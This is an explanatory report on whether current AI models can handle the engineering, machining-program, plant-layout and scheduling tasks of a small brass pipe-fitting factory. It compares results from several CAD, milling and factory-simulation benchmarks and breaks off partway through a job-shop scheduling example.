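# Can Current AI Models Handle the Full Range of Tasks Needed to Build and Run a Factory?

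## What it takes to build and run a factory

In a factory, people and machines turn bought materials into goods in large quantities. Computers have controlled many of the machines for decades, but people still decide what to make, which machines to buy, how to set them up and what to do when a batch comes out wrong. In the last few years, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to sell general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are AI systems trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task. One model can write software, read an engineering drawing and answer a supplier's email, so it is reasonable to ask whether a single model, helped by people, could do the planning, buying, programming, inspection and coordination that a factory needs.

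A model on its own only responds to the input it is given. To get work done, engineers run it in a loop as an agent. The agent reads the situation, calls a tool (such as software that sends an email or runs a simulation), gets the result and repeats these steps until the task ends. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory, checks and feedback, is called the harness. Both the model and the harness can deserve credit for what an agent achieves. If an agent orders brass at a good price, the model may have picked the supplier, while the harness kept the list of suppliers and blocked an earlier order that would have exceeded the budget.

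A small plant might make a single product, a threaded brass fitting that joins two lengths of pipe. If it has to make 10,000 a month and runs 8 hours a day for 20 days, it needs to produce 500 a day, or one good fitting every 57.6 seconds. The product isn't new, so the difficulty is making it to size, at that pace, for less than customers will pay.

### From idea to steady output

O*NET, a public database from the US Department of Labor, describes most of the jobs involved and gives many of their tasks an importance score out of 100. The descriptions are a decent guide to who does what today, though in a plant this small one person would hold several of the jobs.

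The work starts with a customer's needs, such as a pipe size, a pressure, a fluid and a price. A product designer or mechanical engineer turns these into a drawing that specifies the material and every dimension. Each dimension has a tolerance, the permitted deviation from its stated value. If the outside diameter is 16.00 mm with a tolerance of 0.05 mm either way, a fitting that measures 16.04 mm passes and one that measures 16.06 mm is scrap. Tight tolerances cost money, so a manufacturing engineer usually reviews the drawing before anyone cuts metal. O*NET OnLine's *Manufacturing Engineers* scores this review at 73. The top score on the list, 84, goes to the ongoing work of troubleshooting problems with designs, materials or processes.

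A drawing specifies the shape of the fitting but not how to make it. The plant also needs a process plan, the ordered list of operations, tools, clamping positions and settings that turns raw stock into a finished part. For the fitting, the plan might be to face the end of the bar, drill the bore, turn the outside, cut the first thread, cut the piece off, reverse it and thread the other end. A programmer then writes the plan as G-code, the line-by-line instructions that move a computer-controlled machine tool. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Programmers* gives a score of 89 to choosing the sequence of operations and the cutting tools, 85 to watching trial runs or simulations, and 84 to writing the program. Knowing how metal behaves under a cutter therefore matters at least as much as knowing the code. In April 2025, several generations of models ago, Karvonen (2025),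 in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, asked a series of models to plan the machining of one part on a mill and a lathe, and found that all of them still failed badly at the physical reasoning.

Once the engineer knows how long each operation takes, they can work out how many machines the plant needs and where to put them. If a lathe needs 100 seconds per fitting, it makes 288 in a day, so the plant needs two lathes, which leaves about 13% of their time for stoppages. The engineer then draws a floor plan showing where the lathes, washing tank and inspection bench stand, how bar comes in and metal chips go out, and where the power and compressed air lines run.

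Buying is split among four occupations, so an AI system that "does the buying" would take over part of each. The work turns a list of requirements and a set of quotations into orders, then deliveries. Manufacturing engineers purchase equipment and parts, and programmers order the cutting tools. According to O*NET OnLine's *Production, Planning, and Expediting Clerks*, the clerks requisition materials and contact suppliers to check on shipments. Managers approve the spending and sometimes negotiate the prices, according to O*NET OnLine's *Industrial Production Managers*.

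When the lathes arrive, millwrights and mechanics move them into place, assemble, level and calibrate them, and run a first batch. Assembly alone can take a few days to several weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*. Most millwrights train in an apprenticeship that lasts about four years. Each year includes up to 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job work and at least 144 hours of technical instruction.

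The lathes come with their own controllers, but the conveyor, washing tank and guard doors need a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches motors, valves and conveyors in response to sensors. In a small plant, the manufacturing engineer, a mechanic or an outside contractor may program it. The programmer works from a list of sensors and motors and a description of the desired behaviour, such as stopping the belt when the bin is full, and must write a program that stays safe when a sensor breaks.

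Once production begins, a planning clerk turns the orders, the sales forecast and the stock of brass into a schedule, which has to change when a delivery is late or a machine stops. In O*NET's survey, these clerks reported daily contact with other people: 92% had face-to-face discussions every day and 86% were on the telephone every day. Presumably schedulers learn much of what they know in these conversations, and nobody writes it down. At the lathe, an operator loads bar, replaces dull tools and measures finished pieces. The job description *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators* also includes listening to the machine for the sound of a dull cutter or too much vibration.

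Inspectors compare parts with the drawing, decide whether to accept or reject them, and record the measurements. They use calipers and gauges, but more commonly electronic equipment such as coordinate-measuring machines, which locate points on a part's surface in three dimensions. Some manufacturers have automated part of this work with cameras. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors*, people at these manufacturers check the equipment, review its output and pull products at random. The Bureau counted 598,000 inspectors' jobs in the US in 2024 and expects almost the same number in 2034.

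A maintenance mechanic who notices a machine vibrating has to work out whether the cause is worn belts, weak motor bearings or something else, then take the machine apart, replace the part and test the result. The production manager hires, trains and dismisses people, settles their grievances, sets budgets, and keeps the records that prove the plant obeys safety and environmental law. A clerk and an accountant usually handle the accounts. They use invoices, wages and scrap counts to prepare the payroll and tax return and to calculate the cost of a fitting, which is needed to judge whether the plant is worth running.

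### Three readings of "in principle"

The claim that a current model could in principle run this plant can mean three things. The weakest version, coverage, is that the model could do each factory task separately, given suitable tools. A stronger version, integration, is that the same model could handle the whole chain of tasks, with people doing the physical work but not supplying the judgement. The strongest, dependability, is that the model could do all this reliably and cheaply enough to keep the plant in business.

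As a turning tool wears, the outside diameter of the fittings it cuts slowly grows, and someone has to enter a small correction at the lathe. Suppose an operator measures every 25th fitting, which makes 20 measurements a day and 400 a month, and an agent decides on the correction each time. If a fitting that should measure 16.00 mm comes out at 16.03 mm, the agent should take 0.03 mm off the diameter. If it gets the sign wrong and adds 0.03 mm instead, the next fittings come out at 16.06 mm and are all scrap, until the operator measures again 25 pieces later.

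This is an easy test of coverage, because the model returns the right number when given the reading and the drawing. But if it is right 99 times in 100, 400 decisions a month will produce an average of four errors and about 100 spoiled fittings. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without one is 0.99 to the power of 400, or roughly 2%. That chance is 67% if the model is right 99.9% of the time, and 96% if it is right 99.99% of the time.

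Whether four errors a month are too many depends on their consequences. A hundred spoiled fittings are 1% of output, and a plant might tolerate that. But a correction of 3 mm instead of 0.03 mm could drive the tool into the part and stop the lathe for days, and a plant with only two lathes would then miss deliveries. A simple rule in the harness that rejects any correction above 0.1 mm would prevent the crash, making the plant more dependable without changing the model.

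Integration requires an ability that does not show up in any single decision. Suppose the corrections start growing faster in March because the agent switched suppliers in February to get cheaper brass bar, which wears the tools more quickly. The model has to connect the inspection data with its own purchase, weigh the saving on metal against the cost of extra tools and stoppages, and perhaps change the order, the schedule and the price of the fitting. A model could get each step right when asked separately and still never make the connection.

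### What "helped by people" may cover

The claim's phrase about human help is also open to interpretation. People may do physical work on the agent's instructions, such as loading the bar, changing the tool, holding the gauge and tightening the bolt. They may also give legal signatures, because a model cannot sign a lease, hold a permit or answer in court for an injured worker. Two thirds of the production managers in O*NET OnLine's survey reported very high responsibility for the health and safety of others, and the law will require a person in that position whatever software the plant runs.

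Approvals are harder to classify. An owner who confirms or rejects every order above $5,000 changes nothing by approving them all, but does a good part of the buying by turning down every third one. Advice gives the agent knowledge it lacked, as when an operator mentions that a particular alloy tends to grab the drill. In a rescue, someone takes over after the agent has got stuck or made a mess, fixes the problem and hands the work back.

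Coverage allows all of these, provided the model does the task in question. Integration allows hands and signatures, but frequent advice and rescue fit it poorly because they supply judgement. A demonstration that relies on them is as much evidence of the people's ability as of the model's. Hands and judgement also can't always be separated. An operator who hears a dull cutter and changes it without being told has made a decision that wouldn't appear in a log of the agent's actions. Any serious test has to count such help as well as describe it.

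### How much of the work needs a body

In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how much manual work would be left, though for an entire economy and with a different purpose. He asks how fast production could grow if AI and robots replaced all human labour. In the first part, he finds that such an economy could double in about a year. In the fifth, he examines what work it would consist of and whether machines could do it.

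The calculation starts from US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder keeps today's production methods, replaces the workers with computer chips and robots, and looks for the mix of industries that can reproduce itself fastest. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear from that mix. Construction grows from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and fabricated metals, which would include a maker of brass fittings, from 1.0% to 6.4%.

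Binder moves from the industries to the occupations they employ, and then to the tasks in each occupation. O*NET breaks each job down into short standard phrases called "detailed work activities". The planning clerk's list, for example, includes "Order materials, supplies, or equipment". Binder weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities into five groups by what it would take to automate them. The table merges the first two groups, which are tasks that nobody would need to do any more and tasks for a remote worker. The examples come from the fittings plant, not from Binder.

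| What the task requires | Share of the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no longer needed), or a remote worker | Over half | Revising the week's schedule |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Driving the forklift that brings in the bar |
| Perception | 8% | Reading a gauge |
| Movement or dexterity | 33% | Clamping a part, changing a dull tool |

About half of the manual third of the labour is factory work under controlled conditions, and another 32% is outdoor work. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all labour, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder considers this among the hardest work to automate because breakdowns are irregular, but argues that robots could also take over most of the manual work. The remote tasks are mostly data collection, paperwork and coordination, which in Binder's view are not especially demanding.

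The "over half" figure is the share of factory work that does not require a body, not the share that AI can do now. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and asks whether lacking a body would hold it back. Binder did not test any model, but writes that current systems are not close to AGI, reports failed attempts to automate the author's own job, and compares Claude running a small store to a child with a lemonade stand. Only measurements can show how much of the work that doesn't require a body current models can do.

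The shares also describe a single plant less accurately than an economy. Because they are weighted by headcount, an activity that fills someone's day counts the same as one that takes ten minutes. The tasks that disappear in Binder's economy do so because it no longer has workers. Settling grievances is presumably one of them, but a plant where people do physical work for an agent would still need someone to do it.

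Jobs are also harder to separate into computer work and physical work than lists of activities are. Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* counts work as remote only if a person can do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The job of the programmer who writes the G-code is hard to count as remote by that definition, even though working with computers scores 95 in it, higher than any other activity. Of the programmers O*NET OnLine surveyed, 60% also spend their time continually or almost continually using their hands to handle, control or feel objects, tools or controls. They write a program, stand at the machine for the trial run, see what the cutter does and go back to change a line. An agent could take over the writing, but it would need someone or something at the lathe to report what happened.

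## From a drawing to a machining program

Suppose the customer wants the brass fitting to be 40 mm long, with a plain middle section 16.00 mm across, a 9 mm hole through the whole length, and a 14 mm thread that runs for 12 mm on each end. The drawing gives these dimensions, but a programmer has to work out most of what a lathe needs to cut the part.

A lathe spins the bar while a tool moves against it. The programmer first reads the geometry, deciding which surface each dimension belongs to and where it starts and ends, then chooses the stock and how to clamp it. An 18 mm bar leaves 1 mm of brass to remove all round. The clamp, usually a chuck with jaws or a collet that closes around the bar, has to hold the bar steady and leave enough of it exposed to cut. The fitting takes up 40 mm, cleaning up the second end later needs another 0.5 mm, and the cutting-off tool is 3 mm wide, which makes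 43.5 mm. The programmer turns the outside along 46 mm of the bar to give the cutting-off tool room to work, and leaves 50 mm clear of the jaws.

Each cut changes the shape the next tool works on, so the order matters. Facing, or cutting the end of the bar flat, comes first because the machine measures all lengths from that face. The drill has to go deeper than 40.5 mm before the piece is cut from the bar, or the hole will be closed at the far end. The ends have to be slightly thinner than 14 mm before threading because the metal swells as the tool forms the thread. Once the piece is off, the operator turns it round and clamps it by the unthreaded middle, because the jaws would damage the finished thread.

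Then the programmer picks the tools and speeds. The spindle speed in turns per minute is n = 1000 × v ÷ (π × D), where v is the speed of the metal past the tool in metres per minute and D is the diameter in millimetres. At an assumed 150 metres per minute and a diameter of 16 mm, the bar should turn about 2,980 times a minute. If the tool advances 0.1 mm per turn, one pass along 46 mm takes about 9 of the 100 seconds the lathe has for each fitting.

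In G-code, that pass is a line such as `G1 Z-46.0 F0.1`, where G1 means a straight cut, Z the end point along the bar and F how far the tool advances per turn. With G0 in place of G1, the machine would make the same move at full speed and probably break the tool. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software usually computes such lines from a 3D model of the part and the programmer's choices. It can also simulate the program by computing what is left of the bar after subtracting the space each tool sweeps through, then comparing that shape with the design.

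A plan can cover all these steps, read well and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose it calls for sliding 44 mm of a sawn brass bar 46 mm long into the collet, then facing the end until the piece is 40 mm long. Only 2 mm of the brass sticks out, so the tool would remove that and run into the steel collet with another 4 mm still to cut.

### Planning from a picture

OpenAI's o3 made this mistake in Karvonen's April 2025 machining test, where the models worked from a picture of the part. Its plan enclosed 2.2 inches of the part in the collet and then faced it to a finished length of 2.000 inches. For the next lathe operation, the plan clamped the part by its threads, although the main diameter was obviously a better place to grip. Karvonen also noticed that a plan could look reasonable in outline but fill with errors once the model had to give details.

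Karvonen divides the job into four levels of difficulty. The model has to identify the part's features, propose physically possible operations, know what machinists know but seldom write down, and compare several workable plans for cost, simplicity and speed. In 2025, nearly all models were poor at the first level and all failed at the other three.

In a later comment covering models up to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Karvonen reported some progress in identifying features but little or none in spatial or mechanical reasoning. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Preview correctly identified a small hole that GPT-5.5 Pro had mistaken for a slot. But the hole enters the part from the side, and DeepSeek's plan had the operator stand the part upright and drill from the top, which can't produce a side hole. That error is easy to recognize, but the evidence comes from one part and one judge,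 so it can't show how often models fail.

In 2026, the company Amodo ran a more structured test, which its co-founder Andy describes in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Amodo gave models the engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe and asked for the operations in a fixed format. A program then applied 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks to each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether final diameters were within tolerance. Andy treats any score below 100% as a failure in most cases, because one missed step usually spoils the steps after it. A few errors are harmless, such as choosing a clamp that works but takes longer to set up.

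No run produced a working plan for the harder part. The models often failed to return an answer that the program could score, apparently because they got lost in long reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 was particularly prone to this. In some plans, the models confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one. In others, they left out the support for the free end of the bar, though the same models had used it correctly elsewhere. Without that support, the bar bends away from the tool and all the later dimensions come out wrong.

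Most of the plans still had the operations in the right order, and most aimed for the middle of the tolerance band on the finishing cuts. Every model also avoided a trap Andy had put in the list of stock, an aluminium bar that was big enough for the part but left only 5 mm for clamping and cutting off. But most models usually failed to turn the outside far enough to leave room for cutting off, which is the extra length that took the fitting from 43.5 to 46 mm. They also tended to miss that the metal under a thread has to start out undersized, and either error could ruin a batch of fittings.

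Andy then let the models review their plans before submitting them. One version of the review included 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. The scores didn't improve. During the review, a model could see its answer and the conversation so far, but it had no information about what would happen at the lathe.

### From the drawing to a 3D model

In both tests, the AI models went directly from a picture to a plan. In practice, someone usually draws the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software first, because CAM programs work from a 3D model. Several benchmarks cover this step, and AI models have improved at it quickly.

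*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 model-harness combinations on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. In 40 of the tasks, the agent had to rebuild a part from its engineering drawing. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 84.7% on these in September 2026, compared with 62.6% for its predecessor, Opus 5, in the same harness, Claude Code. Opus 5.5 earned at least some credit on all five drawings where Opus 5 had scored zero.

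The other 60 tasks began with a written description. The best average was 55.5% for building a part and 44.4% for building one and then producing a changed version. Chen and her co-authors warn that the three sets contain different parts, so the gaps in scores don't prove that drawings are easier than words. Changes matter to a plant because a customer may want, for example, the same fitting with a 10 mm hole. An engineer would like to change one number and have the rest of the model update.

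These percentages are average scores, not the share of correct models. The benchmark compares each part's shape with a reference to get a geometry score g, checks its dimensions to get a specification score s, and combines them as 2gs ÷ (g + s). A part with g = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.64, and a zero on either gives zero overall. The score can be too harsh because a valid part built in a different way may not match the reference. On one connector, two agents got all 44 dimensions right but scored only 0.42 because of a low geometry score.

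The scoring can also be too lenient. By default, a dimension passes if it is within 1% of the stated value. On the fitting's 16 mm diameter, that allows an error of 0.16 mm, over three times the tolerance on the drawing, so a diameter could pass the check and still be cut to the wrong size. Chen and colleagues work for a CAD company, gNucleus AI, but they have published their tasks and scoring code, so others can check the results. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. GPT-6 Astra did all 100 tasks for about $318, averaging 14 minutes each.

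Overall similarity is also a poor measure of whether a fitting will join onto another part. CADGenBench, a benchmark of 81 mechanical parts, gives this more weight. According to HuggingAI4Engineering's *CADGenBench (Inputs)*, 49 of its tasks start from a drawing and 32 ask for a change to an existing model, and the correct answers are kept private so that nobody can tune a system to them. Under the scoring rules in HuggingAI4Engineering's *Metrics*, an invalid solid gets zero. Otherwise, 40% of the score depends on the overall shape, 40% on whether the part would fit the same fixture, and 20% on whether it has the right number of pieces, through-holes and internal voids. If the fitting's hole stopped just short of the far end, the model would have no through-hole where the design has one. The through-hole count would then earn ((0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1))², or a quarter of its marks, although the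 overall shape would be almost perfect.

Threads have been a particular weakness. *BenchCAD* (May 2026) reported that models got the outlines of parts roughly right but left out threads and rounded edges. Another benchmark, *CAD-bench*, tests whether the designed parts would work by analyzing thread profiles and simulating motion. Agents produced a right-angle gearbox in 96.9% of attempts, but averaged only 4.0% on the full functional test. A pipe fitting is far simpler than a gearbox, but it is also useless if its threads don't mate.

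### Writing the program

Once a 3D model exists, an agent can measure it with code instead of judging a picture by eye. *MillBill* (2026) tests current models on this in milling, where the tool spins and the part stays still. Its 100 test parts came from a public library of CAD models, and 90 needed clamping in more than one position. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received exact CAD files of each part and its stock, along with the material, the tolerance and a list of cutters. They could run Python and had to return the G-code. Each agent had a budget of $2 per part and got no feedback on its programs.

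The system that gives the paper its name instead uses a small neural network to label features such as holes and pockets. Geometry software then decides which of six directions to approach the part from, checking that a cutter can get there. The check matters because the holder is much wider than the cutter. A 40 mm holder extends 15 mm beyond a 10 mm cutter on every side. If the cutter sticks out by 50 mm, it can't reach a point 60 mm below the top of a wall within those 15 mm, because the holder would hit the wall first.

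The software also drafts a standard plan before any language model is involved. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download, may then change the operations, their order, the tools and the cutting settings, but it never writes coordinates. The software computes the tool movements, simulates the cut and reports where the result differs from the design. Qwen can then propose fixes, with at most three attempts per clamping position.

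All the programs went through the same simulator. It places 600,000 points on the surface of each target part and probes four distances from every point, up to the tolerance. If there is still metal at all four distances outside the surface, the point has excess material. If metal is missing at all four distances inside, the tool has gouged the part. The score is

accuracy = Σ (aᵢ × okᵢ) ÷ Σ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the area that point i stands for, and okᵢ is 1 if the point has neither fault and 0 otherwise. The table gives the averages for a tolerance of 0.1 mm.

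| System | Parts scored | Surface within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Excess metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 99 | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 100 | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 82 | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B inside the harness | 100 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| The harness without a language model | 100 | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |

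When Qwen wrote its own code, it scored lower than the uncut stock for the same parts, which would have scored 10.6% because some of its surface is already where it should be. Qwen scored this low even with two rounds of feedback from the simulator, which the larger models did not get. Inside the harness, Qwen beat both larger models, but the last row shows that the harness accounts for nearly all of that result. Adding Qwen to the harness raised accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, improving 43 parts and making 23 worse.

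The comparison with GPT-6 Astra somewhat favors the harness, which could try up to three times for each clamping position and keep the result that did best on the same measure used for the final score. Its first attempts alone averaged 95.6%, so this advantage explains over half of its lead. *MillBill* did not test a frontier model inside the harness, so its results don't show how much better a stronger model would do there.

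Coverage allows a model to use any suitable tools, and a model that can pass a CAD file to the geometry software will get a program that is accurate in simulation. GPT-6 Astra came close using only code it wrote itself, which is stronger evidence of the model's own ability. But if ordinary geometry software scores 97.0% without a language model, a plant doesn't need a broadly competent AI for this part of the job. The model would be more useful before and after this step, for tasks such as reading the customer's notes or noticing that a slightly different design would need one fewer setup.

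### Why 97% accuracy doesn't mean 97 good parts

The accuracy figure is an average over surface area, so a part can score high and still fail inspection. Ignoring the ridges of the threads, the fitting described above has a surface area of about 3,270 mm², of which one flat end makes up about 90 mm². If the program left that end 0.3 mm too long and cut everything else perfectly, the fitting would score 97.2%, but with a length tolerance of 0.1 mm, every piece would be scrap.

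In *MillBill*'s part-by-part results, GPT-6 Astra's programs got 100.0% of the surface right, after rounding, on 29 parts, compared with 14 for Opus 5.5 and one for the harness with Qwen. Astra's average is still lower than the harness's because some of its programs failed badly, including one that got only 1.1% of the surface right. The harness's programs were more often slightly off.

A shop's choice between the two should depend on where the errors are. A thin ridge in a corner may not matter, but a slightly oversized hole for a bearing would. A shop that simulates each program before cutting could catch Astra's worst failures and ask for another attempt. At 0.05 mm, the fitting's own tighter tolerance, Astra also had a slightly higher average, 90.2% against 89.3%.

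Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a different measure in *CNCGEN*. They trained a specialised neural network, rather than a general-purpose model, on about 50,000 artificial machining jobs. Then they tested it on 800 records of real jobs from laboratory milling machines. Experts had selected these records from more than 2,000. The finished shape overlapped with the target by 93%, but even an uncut block overlaps a good deal, because most of a typical block of stock belongs to the finished part. The network left 18% of the metal it should have removed.

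Zhou and colleagues' experiments on artificial jobs also show why a correct list of operations is not enough. In one version, they kept the part of the network that draws the tool's path from taking earlier cuts into account. The share of jobs with exactly the right sequence of operations barely fell, from 82.9% to 82.6%, but the score for removing the right metal, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.31. Amodo's checks cover some positions as well as the order, but a plan could pass them all and still lead to a bad program.

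Using real jobs makes the test more realistic than using artificial parts would, although Zhou and colleagues replayed the jobs in simulation and machined no new parts. The simulation divides space into cells 4 mm wide, which is more than the 3.5 mm thickness of the brass fitting's wall, so the test is too coarse to show whether the network could hold a tolerance.

### How the good and bad results fit together

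In Karvonen's test, models lost track of which part of the metal was inside the clamp. In another test, GPT-6 Astra wrote milling programs that left 94.3% of the surface within 0.1 mm. Some of the difference may be due to progress, since Karvonen's comment covers models older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. But the two tests also gave the models different information and checked for different mistakes.

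Karvonen's models had to infer depth and orientation from a picture. A CAD file describes every surface exactly, so an agent that can run code can look up the depth of a pocket or calculate how far to keep the tool from a wall. In *MillBill*, the agents that wrote their own code still made mistakes, mainly when they had to approach the part from the side and convert its coordinates to match, and when they had to allow for the size of the tool. The first kind of mistake looks like the same difficulty with orientation that Karvonen's models had.

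The simulator contains the stock and the moving cutter but no clamp. If an agent sent it the plan that faces an end buried in the collet, the cutter would pass through where the collet should be and remove the brass, and the plan would get full marks. The simulator also doesn't check whether the tool holder hits the part, or whether the tool bends, vibrates or wears. A score of 94.3% therefore can't show that GPT-6 Astra has stopped making the mistakes that Karvonen found, because the simulator would not have detected most of them.

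The fitting would expose other gaps. It has to be made on a lathe, but the programs in *MillBill* are all for milling, and none of the 100 parts is made of brass. The simulator also leaves out thread-cutting tools, so it doesn't check the threads, which matter most in a pipe fitting. Some of this is easy to fix. Commercial CAM software can include the clamp in its simulation, and a harness with that check would reject the buried end before anyone loaded a bar. Vibration is harder to predict because it depends on the machine, the tool and how firmly the clamp holds. A machinist usually discovers it during the trial run, from the noise and the marks on the first piece, and then has to tell the agent what to change.

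## Laying out the plant and scheduling production

Once the machining program fixes how long each operation takes, the engineer can decide how to divide the work among the machines. If both lathes make complete fittings, at 100 seconds per fitting, the plant produces 72 an hour. The engineer might instead have the first lathe drill, turn and cut off each piece in 40 seconds and the second lathe thread both ends in 55 seconds. Each lathe then changes tools less often, which saves 5 seconds per fitting. A third station washes and inspects the fitting in 30 seconds.

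### Finding the bottleneck

A station's cycle time is the time it spends on one piece. The line can't produce fittings faster than its slowest station, the bottleneck. Here the bottleneck takes 55 seconds per piece, so the limit is 3,600 ÷ 55, or about 65 fittings an hour, and roughly 10,500 in a month of 160 working hours. A faster inspection bench wouldn't raise that limit. If the plant added a second machine at the 55-second station, the pair would finish a piece every 27.5 seconds, and the first lathe would become the bottleneck, at 90 an hour.

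Without the extra machine, the split line meets the target of 10,000 with little to spare. The second lathe needs 7 hours and 38 minutes to thread a day's 500 fittings, so 22 minutes of stoppages would use up the slack. Two lathes that each do the whole job are the better choice here, even though they spend longer on each piece, because neither waits for the other. The engineer could also move some work from the second lathe to the first, known as line balancing. With 47.5 seconds of work on each, the line would make about 76 fittings an hour, but operations seldom divide so evenly, and engineers avoid splitting the cutting of a thread between two machines.

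These figures assume that the second lathe always has a piece to work on. If the first lathe stops for 10 minutes, the second soon runs out, unless there is a buffer between them, which is a tray of pieces from the first lathe. A buffer of eleven pieces would keep the second lathe busy for the 10 minutes, and the first lathe would then need about 27 minutes to refill it. A bigger buffer covers a longer stoppage, but it takes up more space and lets a badly set tool produce more scrap before anyone measures a piece.

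Simple arithmetic stops working when machines break down at random, cycle times vary and two stations share an operator. Engineers then use discrete-event simulation, in which a program keeps a list of upcoming events, jumps to the earliest one, updates the state of the plant and adds any events that follow. In the fittings line, the first lathe passes on a piece at 40 seconds and finishes another at 80. The second lathe is busy until 95, so without a buffer the first has to hold its piece and stand idle for 15 seconds. The program jumps from 40 to 80 to 95. It generates breakdowns at random, and the engineer simulates the month many times to find the average output and how much it varies.

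### Agents that build the simulation

Experts usually build simulations of manufacturing systems by hand in commercial software. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, November 2026) tested whether AI agents could build them instead. The researchers wrote SimuLean, a free 3D simulator with commands designed for AI agents, and ran Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 18 tasks. The easiest was to simulate a single machine, and the hardest were to simulate two production lines from published data.

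The agent starts from a short written description. One task describes four machines in a row, with a buffer for three parts between each machine and the next, and random processing times that average 3.3, 4.3, 3.0 and 3.7 minutes. The agent has to add the machines and buffers, connect them, set the times, run the simulation, and report the hourly output and how busy each machine is. The slowest machine limits this line to just under 14 parts an hour, and the random variation lowers the output further.

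A separate program ran the agent's finished model and compared it with a reference model, ignoring the agent's own report. A model passed if its output and machine use were within 5% of the reference and its queues and waiting times were within 15%. Opus built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, including all 12 attempts at the published production lines. A valid model typically took two minutes and cost about $1.14. On two of the tasks, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira built the models by hand, which took 12 to 14.5 minutes, compared with about 1.5 minutes for the agent.

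Ordinary geometry software accounted for nearly all of the best system's accuracy in the milling tests, but SimuLean contributed much less to Opus's. When Opus wrote six of the models from scratch with SimPy, a general simulation library for Python, all 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean. It also used about one thirtieth of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The Python task defined more precisely what to measure, which probably explains why Opus avoided the three errors it made in SimuLean. SimuLean gives an engineer a 3D plant to look at, but Opus didn't need it to get the right answer, so the result is good evidence of the model's own ability.

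Across both AI models and several versions of the tools, 36 of 243 attempts failed, but the failures are more worrying than that number suggests. Six hit a token limit, while the other 30 produced a simulation that ran normally but gave wrong answers. In half of these, the agent stopped the stations for the operator's break but not the operator, who therefore appeared busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. In two attempts, the agent found the best way to divide the buffer space but read minutes as hours, which made the output 60 times too low.

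In nine cases, the request said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. Every agent doubled it again without asking a question. In the fittings plant, the same misreading would raise an order from 10,000 a month to 20,000 and the number of lathes from two to four. An automatic check that each model could be built and run caught none of the 30 errors. Eight further checks caught 16 but also flagged 21 valid models, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote these checks knowing what had gone wrong. Checking the model alone cannot show that it describes the wrong plant.

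### A real workshop

The same researchers gave Opus a much larger job, based on a workshop that welds steel joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines. The workshop has 13 operators, a welding robot and four overhead cranes, and the description ran to about 2,400 words. Opus had to rebuild a published model of the workshop, check it, try different staffing levels and look for a cheaper design. This took between one and a half and three hours and cost $20 to $50 in SimuLean, compared with about 14 minutes and $2 in Python. The researchers estimate that an engineer would need about two weeks.

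At first, the three Python models estimated 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, while the published model, which experts had built, estimated 4.84. The researchers went through the published model stage by stage and found that one step occupied the wrong crane. With the error corrected, the published model's estimate was 4.98 days, and nine new models that Opus built from the corrected description all came within 0.4% of that.

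So an agent's model was good enough to expose a mistake by experts, and cheap enough to make building every important model twice reasonable. But Opus worked from an unusually complete description. One of the two researchers had helped build the original model and prepared the description from it, and the pair revised it whenever they found that it had missed a rule. The owner of a new plant would first have to collect all those times, rules and failure rates.

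The mistake also shows how an error in the description can affect a spending decision. One agent, working from the first version, had identified the cutting station and its crane as the bottleneck. That version wrongly assigned the crane a step that another crane should have handled, so an owner who trusted the analysis might have paid for extra capacity in the wrong place.

The description included the position of every station, so Opus sized the workshop but didn't arrange it. Arrangement can change the result. In a separate experiment, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira simulated two automatic carts serving three machines through narrow aisles. With a fixed time for every trip, a part took 787 seconds on average to pass through the system. When the simulation included the carts' physical movement and the resulting traffic jams, the average rose to 983 seconds.

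### Scheduling several products

A plant with one product hardly needs a schedule beyond the day's quantity. Scheduling gets harder when the plant takes on other work and each order has its own route through the machines, which engineers call a job shop. Suppose the owner adds a mill and accepts three orders:

| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lathe, 2 hours | Mill, 4 hours |
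| B | Lathe, 3 hours | Mill, 1 hour |
| C | Mill, 2 hours | Lathe, 2 hours |

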